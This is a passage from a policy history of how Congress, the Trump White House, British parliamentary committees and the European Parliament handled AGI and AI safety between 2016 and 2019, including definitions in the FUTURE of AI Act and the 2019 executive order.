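Brockman mainly asked the government to measure progress in AI, so that it could rely on forecasts instead of intuition. He wanted neither panic nor complacency. When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether the government needed a new agency, Brockman said that existing ones could do the job by providing standard environments for testing AI and holding competitions to solve their own problems. A unit of the Pentagon had already held such a competition on satellite images.

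Such competitions would measure how well AI performed particular tasks but show much less about whether one system was becoming able to do many, which is what someone watching for AGI most needs to know.

Lipinski mentioned the 2016 research plan in his opening statement, but no member asked whether officials were still watching for milestones towards AGI, as the White House had recommended in 2016. Congress could have demanded their reports, and the hearing was an obvious occasion to do so.

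Brockman also recommended that governments prepare for international coordination. He suggested that officials measuring AI in different countries would have a practical reason to talk to one another and could begin by agreeing on common measures. He warned that creating AGI in a more hostile climate would probably lead to a worse result. Later in the hearing, Weber asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States "in a really bad spot". All three witnesses, including Brockman, said yes. A country can want both to lead and to cooperate, but legislators who remembered only Brockman's answer to Weber would have had a reason to race other countries.

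Brockman called safety research critically important, but neither of his formal recommendations was to fund it. He came closer in a written answer about training, where he suggested more grants without conditions, particularly for socially useful research that companies might neglect. Carbonell wanted more money for AI research in general but made no separate request for safety research. He estimated that charging companies $30,000 for each of 100,000 additional work visas would raise $3 billion a year for scholarships.

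Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, asked who was protecting AI research from spies. Brockman said that researchers published most of their work and that each company decided what was too powerful to share. The hearing then moved on without discussing whether government should have a say in those decisions.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, had used neural networks in the 1990s and was struck by how much more powerful computers had become. He expected a huge leap forward even without new ideas about algorithms. He asked whether any witness thought Congress had enough technical expertise to deal with issues like this, and none said it did. Congress had stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. Foster wanted it back, partly because the GAO's report on AI relied on a meeting of experts that was already a year old.

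### The GAO's assessment

The GAO published its report, *Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Opportunities, Challenges, and Implications*, in March 2018, after bringing together 21 experts in July 2017. The report focused on cybersecurity, self-driving vehicles, criminal justice and finance. In his summary for the House Science Committee, Persons defined general AI as intelligence "comparable to a human, or beyond" across the situations in which people interact. This definition covers both AGI and superintelligence, which would raise different problems.

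The written summary attributes the view that AGI was decades away to "some observers". When Persons spoke, he said without attribution that AGI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". Members who only listened to him would have heard a firmer forecast than the summary supports.

After the hearing, Comstock asked Persons what research would best advance AGI, and whether AGI could make cyberattacks worse than the largest data thefts of recent years. The GAO had defined AGI and relayed a rough date for its arrival, but Persons replied that its assessment had not focused on the difference between narrow AI and AGI, and that the office had not studied how much damage an AGI attack might do.

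Two of the GAO's experts made remarks that bear on control. One pointed out that engineers would have to design systems for environments where nobody could foresee everything that might go wrong. Another described a program built to make money that does so by manipulating a market. Because the law against manipulation depends on intent, it was unclear how a court could convict the program's creator. This is a legal version of the problem of badly written goals, and it could arise with quite simple software.

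### The FUTURE of AI Act

Six months before the House hearing, several members of Congress had tried to put a definition of AGI into law. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey and Representatives John Delaney and Pete Olson introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act on 12 December 2017. Young and Olson were Republicans and the others Democrats. *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), from Young's office, called the bill the first of its kind.

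The bill would have had the secretary of commerce set up a committee to advise on AI. Its 19 voting members would have been six from industry, six from civil society, five from universities or research and two from labour groups. They would have had 540 days to report to the secretary and Congress. The committee could have funded up to half of its spending with private donations, and the bill did not bar AI companies from donating.

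The U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* defines AGI as a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". The bill evidently adapts the White House definition, since much of the wording is identical, but the White House definition required only cognitive ability. A machine that did every kind of mental work better than any scientist, but could not comfort a grieving friend or notice that a joke had caused offence, would be AGI under the White House definition but not under the bill's.

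The addition therefore made the test harder to pass in a way that had little to do with danger. A system could take over most office work or pursue a badly written goal without emotional skill. Social skill is more relevant, since a system that could persuade and deceive people would be harder to control, but the bill required all three kinds of ability.

The word "apparently" makes the bill's test somewhat easier, because the machine would only have to behave convincingly as if it had feelings. Carbonell told Dunn that existing methods could probably teach a system when to say sorry, but that this would not be the same as feeling sorry.

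The sponsors also adopted the White House's description of narrow AI as systems for specific applications, such as strategic games and translation. Under these definitions, a system that could translate, write software and answer medical questions, but fell short of a person in other ways, would be neither narrow nor general. This arguably describes today's general-purpose models.

The gap would have mattered little in practice, because the definition of AGI had almost no legal effect. Outside the definitions, the term appears once, in a clause directing the committee to advise on the development of AGI and narrow AI. No licence, ban, budget or duty to report depended on whether a system was AGI. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who write AI laws, explains that a definition can greatly affect a law's scope and enforcement, but this bill contained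 nothing to enforce against a developer. It also let the committee revise the definitions.

The bill's sponsors defined AGI but gave the committee nothing in particular to do about it. The bill lists ten subjects for advice and twelve for study, including investment, jobs, bias, privacy and rural communities, but not the safety or control of advanced AI. The committee could have chosen to study that under a clause allowing "other matters". The law-journal article *Everything Is Not Terminator* instead objected to the distinction between narrow AI and AGI, calling it "nice but unnecessary" because AGI was not coming any time soon. That is a poor reason to leave out a definition, which takes little effort to write and may be easier to agree on before any company has money at stake.

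Neither chamber voted on the bill. LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) lists the Senate version as dead, with no action after the day it was introduced and referred to committee. The House version gained eight cosponsors, and ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) dates its last major action to 22 May 2018. Both versions expired when that Congress ended in January 2019.

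### What survived in the defence act

On 13 August 2018 President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which put part of the bill into law. Section 238 required the Pentagon to coordinate its AI work under a senior official, and section 1051 created a national commission. Both sections define AI in the same five parts, which closely follow the five parts of the FUTURE of AI Act's definition.

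| The bill of December 2017 | The defence act of August 2018 |
|---|---|
| Systems that handle unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or learn from experience | Kept, with learning tied to data sets |
| Systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities, such as perception and planning | Kept, as a separate part |
| The more human-like a system is at its tasks, the more it uses AI | Dropped |
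| Systems that think like humans, and systems that act like humans | Combined, without the bill's reference to the Turing test |
| Techniques that approximate a cognitive task, including machine learning | Kept |
| Systems that act rationally to achieve goals | Kept |
| Definition of narrow AI | Dropped |
| Definition of AGI | Dropped |

The act did not keep the definition of AGI, most likely because neither section used the term. An AGI would still have counted as AI under the act, since it would think or act like a human and pursue goals. But a fairly simple program that learns from data would also have counted, and the act's definition of AI gave officials no way to distinguish the two.

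Section 238 also gave the secretary of defense a year to define AI for the department. In the defense act for 2021, Congress replaced the five-part definition with a shorter one. The newer definition, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, begins with "a machine-based system" and does not single out AGI either.

Section 1051 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was in some ways a successor to the advisory committee that the FUTURE of AI Act had proposed. It too would study AI and make recommendations, but its subject was national security and defence, and section 1051 reserved no seats for civil society or labour. Leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce chose one.

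Congress told the commission to study American competitiveness, foreign progress, research funding, the workforce, ethics and data. It also asked the commission to examine the risks of military AI, including issues under the laws of war and the danger that AI might escalate a conflict. Studying escalation could have led the commission to consider races between countries, one of the researchers' main worries. Congress did not list loss of control over a very capable system, but the commission could consider it in its general review of advances in AI. The commission first met in 2019, so it had no effect on policy in 2018.

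The House Oversight Committee's information technology subcommittee acted more quickly. After three hearings, its leaders, Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, published *Rise of the Machines*, a white paper on AI policy, in September 2018. The paper's four main subjects were jobs, privacy, bias and the malicious use of AI. They did not include AGI escaping human control, and all four concerned how people use AI and how that use affects others.

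By December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* by the news site Transformer, but none had become law. Each would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, where the FUTURE of AI Act would have placed its advisers.

### California's resolution

Of the legislatures, California's probably came closest to taking a position on superintelligence. In August 2018 it adopted a resolution, introduced by Assembly member Kevin Kiley, endorsing the Asilomar Principles, a set of norms from researchers in 2017 that includes principles on superintelligence. The resolution was closer to what the safety researchers wanted than anything in the FUTURE of AI Act.

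The resolution expressed the legislature's support for the principles but did not require developers to follow them or any state agency to check whether they did. It added an elected body's approval to norms that many researchers had already signed, which might have made those norms slightly more awkward to disregard. This fits Baum's argument that developers respond better to norms within their field than to rules from outside. But a legislature is also outside the field, and there is little reason to think the vote changed what any laboratory did.

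California could have done more, because OpenAI and Google were both based there. The following month it passed a binding law on a much simpler kind of AI. Under that law, a company or campaign may not use an automated account that poses as a person to sell Californians something or influence their vote.

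## What did the Trump administration change in 2017 and 2018?

Donald Trump became president in January 2017, three months after the Obama White House published its views on AGI. In May 2018 Everitt and colleagues wrote that the new administration had abandoned its predecessor's work on AI policy "to focus mainly on military spending on AI and cyber-security". If so, the administration had probably also dropped the plan to watch for AGI.

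Their source was the New York Times article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, published that February, which makes a weaker claim. AI experts told the newspaper that the White House had done little to follow through on the "economic call to arms" in the 2016 reports. The article does not describe the effort as abandoned or discuss cyber-security. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, said in it that AI had been a priority "since Day 1" for both national security and the economy.

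### Empty desks in 2017

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had run the 2016 workshops, shrank from 135 staff under President Obama to 45 by November 2017, according to CBS News' *Donald Trump's science office is a ghost town*. It had no director until January 2019. Kratsios, a political science graduate and former chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel, ran it in the meantime.

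John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, told CBS News that a week before the inauguration, the office's leaders met one member of Trump's team for an hour to discuss the transition. He said they passed on a book of more than 100 chapters and "never heard a peep back". Holdren was a harsh critic of Trump, but a source who had been in the room also described the meeting as brief. The officials who had written the AGI passage therefore had little chance to explain it to their successors.

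The National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which was supposed to watch for signs of AGI, survived. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but mentioned only one policy lead on the subject, "who does a lot of data work". Three months later, Kratsios gave The New York Times a more encouraging account, saying that many OSTP staff were exploring AI issues. He also met with an Obama-era committee that coordinated AI policy across the government.

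The administration does not seem to have withdrawn either of the 2016 documents. It had no need to withdraw the White House report, because the report's recommendations were not binding, and it kept the research plan until it published an update in 2019.

The administration's best-known remark about AI in 2017 came from Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who said in March that robots would not displace people for "50 to 100" years and that the issue was "not even on our radar screen". In May he told a congressional hearing that he had meant something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, and that ordinary robotics had already arrived. R2-D2 can repair spaceships, break into computers and make its own plans, so the forecast he described in May was closer to one about AGI than one about automation.

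The forecast was defensible as a central guess because it fell between the median forecasts for tasks and for occupations in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. But the researchers surveyed also saw some chance of a much earlier date, which is a reason for someone to keep monitoring the subject.

### AI becomes a national priority

The National Security Strategy (White House, 2017), published in December, discussed AI mainly in its chapter on prosperity. That chapter listed AI, gene editing, encryption and other emerging technologies as "critical to economic growth and security", and said that AI in particular was progressing rapidly. A later chapter warned that rivals could use AI to analyse stolen and commercial data, and that China was using it to rate its citizens' loyalty.

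These passages do not mention AGI or machines that escape human control. The strategy calls Russia's nuclear weapons "the most significant existential threat to the United States". It also tells agencies to improve their understanding of global science and technology trends so that the country keeps its advantage over competitors. This overlaps with the 2016 recommendation to monitor AI abroad, but the earlier report also recommended that officials look for milestones on the way to AGI. C4ISRNET (2018), a military technology news site, concluded that AI had officially become a national priority but that the administration's plans for advancing it were unclear.

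AI also became more prominent in the annual memos that set research priorities for agencies' budgets. The August 2017 memo included machine learning and autonomous systems in a list of emerging technologies, quoted in AIP's *White House Releases R&D Priorities for Its Next Budget Request*. The July 2018 memo made "American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Information Sciences and Strategic Computing" one of eight priority areas, according to ASME's *White House Establishes FY2020 Research and Development Priorities* (2018).

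Policy experts told Eos, a science news magazine, that the White House's budget proposals did not reflect the goals in the 2017 memo. The American Association for the Advancement of Science calculated that the administration's 2018 budget would cut science and technology research across the government by 15 percent.

The administration's figures for AI spending are hard to reconcile. It told The New York Times that spending was about $1 billion in 2015 and $3 billion in 2017, but warned that the two totals might not be comparable. Three months later, the White House said in a fact sheet that unclassified spending on AI and related technologies had grown by more than 40 percent since 2015. Growth of 40 percent from the $1.1 billion that the Obama administration had reported for 2015 would give a total of only about $1.5 billion. The 2017 budget year had also begun before Trump took office,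 so his administration wasn't responsible for all of the increase.

The administration's spending plans offer some support for the claim that it cared mainly about military AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its $2 billion AI Next programme later in 2018. Even spread over five years, that would be $400 million a year, more than three times what the National Science Foundation spent annually on core AI research. But the White House's own events and documents dealt with business at least as much as with the military.

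### The summit of May 2018

On 10 May 2018, the White House held a summit on AI for American industry. More than 100 officials, researchers and business leaders attended, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). They discussed research, workers' skills, regulatory barriers and uses of AI in industries such as farming, energy, finance and healthcare.

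One of the five workshops in 2016 was about safety and control, but no session at the summit was. The workshops were open to the public, while the summit was closed to the media, according to the technology news site GeekWire. The summit's official summary does not mention AGI, superintelligence or long-term safety.

In his speech at the summit, Kratsios took job losses more seriously than Mnuchin had. He said that some were inevitable and that the government could not "sit idle" and hope the market would deal with them. He proposed apprenticeships, short retraining courses and more teaching of computer science.

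### Reasons for a light hand

Kratsios was much less willing to intervene in the technology itself. He said the most significant thing the government could do was often "to get out of the way". His administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and would not try to solve problems that did not exist. He did not say which beasts he meant, but a listener who worried about superintelligence could reasonably have thought he was dismissing that concern.

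Kratsios also argued that strict rules drive inventions abroad without stopping them. Drones were delivering medicine in Africa, he said, but because of American regulations "what saves lives in Rwanda is banned in Raleigh". Erdélyi and Goldsmith had started from a similar premise that year, that developers can move to the country with the weakest rules, but they concluded that countries should agree on common rules rather than have few. Kratsios ruled out some common rules when he said that the United States would not limit itself with "international commitments rooted in fear" of worst-case scenarios.

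He also argued that it was too early to regulate AI. The government had not regulated electric light, the telephone or flight before Edison, Bell and the Wright brothers made them work. He said AI was still in its infancy and would take decades to develop. Most of its benefits and challenges were unknown, but he said this was "no excuse for preemptive government intervention".

The history is broadly right. Congress passed its first major civil aviation law in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. But early aircraft crashed one at a time, and engineers could study the wreckage. The precedent is useful for drones and diagnostic software, but much less useful for a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible. Ignorance about the dangers is a good reason not to write detailed rules yet, but it is also a reason to fund safety research, which Kratsios did not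 discuss.

Kratsios was closer to the safety researchers on regulation than his tone suggests. In 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI had both advised against broad regulation, which he also rejected.

The administration's other main aim was to keep the American lead in AI. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lead can make the leader safer. If both teams know each other's capabilities, a policy that doubled the lead would let the leader be up to twice as cautious, but if it also doubled the enmity between the teams, the leader would be no safer than before. Kratsios wanted the lead for the sake of American industry and workers, and did not propose using any of it to allow more caution.

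Some of the barriers that the administration said it had removed show how modest the policy was in practice:

- In September 2017 the Department of Transportation updated its guidance for makers of self-driving cars, which was voluntary.
- In October Trump allowed states and local governments to try out drone operations that federal rules otherwise prohibited.
- In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration approved an AI device that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes.

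The third is an odd example of removing a barrier, because a regulator reviewed a medical product and allowed its sale. All three concerned narrow AI, and none changed what a company could do in its laboratory.

### The Select Committee on AI

At the summit, Kratsios announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of the government's most senior research officials. OSTP, the National Science Foundation and DARPA would co-chair it. Its members included the director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and senior officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy. The National Security Council and the budget office would also send representatives.

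The committee added a layer to the structure from the Obama years. It belonged to the same National Science and Technology Council and would direct the existing subcommittee on machine learning and AI. The National Science Foundation, DARPA and IARPA had all helped to write the 2016 research plan. The Trump administration put more senior people in charge of this work, which suggests that it had not abandoned its predecessor's effort.

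Under its charter, the committee would coordinate agencies' research, recommend priorities, encourage partnerships with companies and universities, and give outside researchers more access to federal data and computers. The charter mentioned fields such as robotics, computer vision and language processing, but not AGI, superintelligence or long-term safety. Members could still have discussed AGI, because the charter allowed the committee to take up "significant national and international policy matters".

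The subcommittee was supposed to report milestones to senior officials, and the new committee gave it a standing group of them to report to. This could have filled a gap in the 2016 plan, but the committee's charter did not call for such reports. OSTP described the subcommittee's continuing role as a "community of practice for Federal AI researchers", which sounds more like a place to exchange ideas than a group that watches for milestones.

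### Supporters and critics

The policy's critics mostly wanted the government to do more to help AI. Robert Seamans, an economist who had worked in the Obama White House, called the period before the summit "a huge missed opportunity" in Fox Business' *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*. Naveen Rao, who led AI products at the chipmaker Intel, said the American lead had "happened organically" while other countries were now organising. Thomas Kalil, a former senior official at OSTP, told The New York Times the proposed research cuts were "precisely the wrong direction" when China had made AI a priority.

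James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, agreed with the administration about light regulation but wanted the government to do more. In *Trump is MIA on AI*, Pethokoukis called for more money for science, more immigration and a proper science adviser, and suggested that officials return to the 2016 plan.

Even Jack Clark, the policy head of OpenAI, whose mission was to build AGI, did not raise safety in the remarks The New York Times quoted. He regretted the lack of a national strategy and of "full-throated support, including financial support", and noted the economic value of having research laboratories nearby. The coverage presented the White House as losing to China, but did not report that anyone thought it was neglecting the control of advanced AI.

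### The executive order of February 2019

The administration first set out its policy formally on 11 February 2019, in the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so it has more force than a speech or a report. The order created the American AI Initiative, made the Select Committee its coordinator, and gave agencies tasks based on the summit's themes.

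| Subject | What the order required |
|---|---|
| Research | Agencies must treat AI as a priority and budget an "appropriate" amount |
| Data and computing | Agencies must look for ways to give researchers more access |
| Regulation | The budget office must write guidance for agencies within 180 days and publish a draft for comment |
| Standards | The Commerce Department must plan federal work on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems" |
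| Workers | Existing fellowship and training programmes must consider AI a priority |
| Foreign rivals | Officials must draw up a plan, possibly secret, to protect the American advantage |

The order provided no new money. It required guidance on regulation to include ways to reduce barriers while protecting civil liberties, privacy and security, so the light approach to regulation did not mean having no rules. After the order came out, the futurist Amy Webb told Fortune (2019) that the White House and the Pentagon had "very little understanding" of what AI was and how it worked.

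The order's definition of AI does little to refute Webb. In the order, "artificial intelligence" means "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes and data. This definition works for counting spending, but it is circular. Read literally, it also excludes any system that a company builds with its own money, although the order's section on regulation clearly concerns such systems. AGI, superintelligence and long-term safety do not appear in the order. Its work on standards comes closest to these topics, since methods for making a system reliable might also help with more capable systems.

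### Was the silence on AGI a change of policy?

Regulation changed very little. The 2016 White House report had concluded that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" and had proposed no rules for AGI. An official who accepted that judgement could write a whole AI strategy without mentioning AGI. The administration's silence is what one would expect under the same-policies claim, because officials do not need to discuss AGI if the right policies do not depend on it.

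But the Obama administration had also asked for "some attention" to superintelligence, regular reports on milestones, and research on managing long-term challenges. The summit report, the committee's charter and the executive order include none of these. The research plan still called for work on long-term safety, and its 2019 update kept that passage.

This is at least as likely to have come from neglect as from a decision. There is no sign that anyone in the new administration reviewed the arguments for watching for AGI and rejected them. OSTP lost two-thirds of its staff, including the computer scientist who had led the work on the report. Holdren doubted that the office was still advising the president on what AI meant for security and the economy. The 2016 recommendations had no deadlines, budget or legal force, so a new administration could let them lapse without announcing anything.

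The US attitude to other countries changed more clearly. In 2016 officials had recommended a strategy for international engagement on AI, and the Trump administration kept talking to allies. In March 2018 it negotiated a statement on AI with the other G7 countries that dealt with economic growth and public trust in the technology. However, Kratsios refused to accept commitments based on worst-case scenarios, which went beyond anything in the 2016 report. Six weeks later, Greg Brockman of OpenAI advised Congress to prepare for international coordination on AGI, which might have required such commitments.

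## What did European governments and the European Union say about AGI?

The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House published its report on AI. The committee opened its inquiry after it asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government could not produce one. The report draws on 67 written submissions and testimony from 12 witnesses. Committees of this kind can only make recommendations, and the government is expected to reply but does not have to accept them.

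### What the Commons committee heard

AGI came up at once in the first hearing, held on 24 May, whose transcript is also titled *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The chair, Nicola Blackwood, quoted Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and asked where the technology stood. Nick Jennings, who spoke for a Royal Society working group on machine learning, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

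Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute said that, across several surveys, the average expert saw an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of it in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists, but thought they still knew the technology better than outsiders did.

Blackwood then asked what legislators should do. Cotton-Barratt said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that Parliament should not try to write any. But he said its rules for current systems should remain sound after "quite radical improvements in capabilities", because arrangements tend to stay in place once they are made. For example, a rule that a person must check every loan decision a machine makes works if the system makes fifty decisions a day, but if it makes a million, the checker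 can do little more than click "approve".

This advice fits the White House's claim that near-term policy should cover much the same subjects whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It also implies that the fears might affect how lawmakers write the rules, a possibility the White House did not consider.

Jim Dowd, a Labour member, pointed out that even ordinary software is seldom released without faults, and asked how anyone could adequately safeguard systems that keep learning. Jennings answered that engineers could prove useful things about software that doesn't change, if they were willing to pay for the work. Scientists did not yet have a general method for doing this with software that adapts, and Jennings wanted more basic research to find one.

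### Limits on the progress of AI

The committee's report discusses general AI in one paragraph. It states that nobody had developed such a system and that people still disagreed about whether it was possible and when it might come. It then quotes an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, who warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake ever". The paragraph doesn't include Cotton-Barratt's probabilities or any judgment like the White House's that long-term concerns should have little impact on policy.

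On safety, the committee cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as the White House did. It also mentioned work by DeepMind and the University of Oxford on a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid interruption. The Future of Humanity Institute had asked the White House to fund research on this problem, but the White House report did not discuss it.

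The committee thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field, but it recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The committee did not say what kind of limits it meant, but none of the White House's 23 recommendations involved considering limits on AI's progress.

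The Future of Humanity Institute and three similar groups had suggested a commission modelled on Mary Warnock's committee on in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. Her committee proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, and Parliament made it law in 1990. That limit is easy to check, but nobody had proposed an equally clear measure of how advanced an AI system was.

The UK government replied in January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. It never set up a standing commission to advise on limits.

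### Why the House of Lords set AGI aside

The British government was more interested in growth. In March 2017 it announced a review by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of the AI company BenevolentAI. Their report that October made 18 recommendations on skills, data, research and wider use of AI, with the aim of making Britain the best place in the world for businesses developing the technology. The government responded in its November white paper on industrial strategy.

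The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the House of Lords, the UK's unelected upper chamber, collected 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses before publishing *AI in the UK* in April 2018. The report defines AGI as a machine with broad cognitive abilities that can think, "or at least simulate convincingly", all the intellectual capacities of a human being, and potentially surpass them. It adds that such a machine would be "intellectually indistinguishable from a human being". These statements do not fit together well, since a machine that far surpassed people would be easy to tell apart from them.

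After defining AGI, the committee focused on narrow AI, which had progressed quickly and was likely to affect people's lives the most. Its report used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise. In the summary, the committee acknowledged that its members had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

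The committee's main factual reason was that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI, and its only cited source for this was written evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The claim was reasonable if progress means a system that comes close to a person in every area, but less reasonable if it includes methods that work on more kinds of problem, as AlphaZero's did.

Some witnesses told the committee that films and sensational reporting had made the public too afraid of AI, and that talk of remote threats such as superintelligent AGI distracted people from more immediate problems. The committee cited the technology writer John Naughton and Toby Walsh, who had also argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Other witnesses feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

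A parliamentary committee's limited attention is a reason to spend less time on AGI than on bias or jobs, but one official assigned to follow AGI research would have taken very little attention from either. Researchers who fear a backlash also have an interest in calming the public, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to check what they say. However, Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič told the committee that scientists often exaggerated what AI could do in order to win grants.

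British officials had some reason to distrust bold predictions. In a 1973 report for the Science Research Council, James Lighthill doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century, if ever. It did not, although some researchers had promised to solve the problem "within a generation". The Lords committee recounted this history and concluded that caution was wise about the excitement of 2018 too. It also wanted Britain to invest in neglected kinds of AI, not only deep learning, although deep learning later produced the general-purpose models of the 2020s.

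### What the Lords wanted instead

Several of the committee's proposals could still have been useful for AGI:

- If companies did not make their systems easier to understand, regulators might have to prohibit "the use of opaque technology in significant and sensitive areas of life".
- Research funders should insist that applicants show an awareness of how others might misuse their work.
- The government should help to convene a global summit to agree on norms for designing, developing, regulating and using AI.

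A ban on opaque systems in sensitive areas would have been stronger than anything in the White House report. It would also have applied to an AGI whose reasoning nobody could follow, without lawmakers having to decide whether the system was an AGI. But it would have covered only the use of a system, so a company could still have built and tested an opaque AGI in its laboratory.

The Lords committee thought that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. In its reply of June 2018, the government agreed that blanket rules for AI would be a mistake. It was already setting up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on the use and governance of data and AI. The centre had no powers over developers, and its first large projects covered online targeting and bias in automated decisions. The Lords debated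 the committee's report that November (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018).

Britain held a global summit on AI in November 2023, and loss of control over advanced systems was one of its subjects. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated the topic its committee had set aside. In that debate, *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister acknowledged that nobody can be sure how AI will develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. The minister pointed to the government's AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and declined to speculate about new legislation. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on possible future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", a kind of threat that some of the committee's witnesses had called remote.

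### How the European Parliament lost a sentence about extinction

The European Parliament came closer than either British chamber to adopting the researchers' main fear. In May 2016 its legal affairs committee received a draft resolution on robots from Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. The European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) warns that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people do not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

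The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution that the full Parliament passed on 16 February 2017, is much milder. It reduces the warning to a statement that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The legal affairs committee's final text of 27 January, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), already contained this shorter version.

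| Subject | Draft of May 2016 | Resolution of February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | Within a few decades | In the long term |
| Possible result | Loss of control, perhaps extinction | None given |
| Best hope | "Virtually unbounded prosperity" | Efficiency, savings and better services |
| Research on risks | Programmes with short-term checks on their results | Research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" |
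| Human control | No general demand in the opening principles | Humans must have control "at all times" |
| European agency for robotics and AI | Parliament calls for one | Parliament asks the Commission to consider one |

The members removed both the most extreme hope and the most extreme fear, so they may simply have wanted a more sober text. They also strengthened two of the remedies. The final resolution asks for research into long-term risks and insists on human control at all times, both more plainly than the draft did. But it no longer explains why anyone might lose control. The sentence on control comes just before a warning about people growing emotionally attached to robots, so a reader could easily think both were about machines that care for the elderly.

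### Rules made for robots

The resolution's detailed proposals fit AGI poorly. Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots, and it listed "at least a minor physical support" among the features of a smart robot, which suggests a machine with a body. A program running on rented computers might not count, even if it could do everything a person can do at a desk.

Parliament's demand for transparency was much broader. It said that an AI system's computations must always be reducible "to a form comprehensible by humans". The neural networks of 2017 did not meet this standard. JASON had told the Pentagon a month earlier that nobody could predict a network's behavior from the numbers inside it. Taken literally, the demand would have ruled out most of the AI that Parliament hoped would bring savings and better services.

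Parliament also wanted safety evaluations before new robots and AI systems went on the market, in line with the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before there is proof of harm. The White House had written that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it was safe. Both checks would apply when a product left the laboratory, which might be too late for a system that could do harm during training or testing.

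Most of the resolution is about civil liability, meaning who pays when a robot injures somebody. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works badly for very large disasters because a company can't pay more than it has, and would pay nothing if the disaster left nobody to sue. If a company worth €10 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing €10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is €100 billion, but the company can expect to pay only €100 million.

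None of this was law. The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, describes the resolution as a request that the Commission, the EU's executive, propose a directive. The Commission can refuse such a request if it gives reasons, and by the end of 2018 it had not proposed the directive.

### The Commission's strategy and its expert group

The Commission published its own AI strategy on 25 April 2018. It called for more investment, preparation for changes in the labour market, and an ethical and legal framework, and it promised ethics guidelines by the end of the year. In their review that May, Everitt and colleagues still described an overall European framework as missing. They reported that EU bodies and their industrial partners had committed more than €3 billion to research on AI and robotics, but this total does not show how much went to long-term safety.

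The Commission asked a group of 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to write the guidelines. One member was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute. On 18 December 2018 the group published a paper on definitions and a draft of the guidelines.

In the paper on definitions, the experts described general AI as a system able to perform most of the activities that humans can. This test is easier than the White House's in that it asks for "most" activities rather than the full range of cognitive tasks, but harder in that human activities include physical ones such as cooking and climbing stairs. The experts noted that general AI would require abilities that nobody knew how to build, including common-sense reasoning and the ability of a machine to define its own purpose. A machine would not need that last ability to pose the danger that worried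 safety researchers, since it can do great harm pursuing a purpose people gave it.

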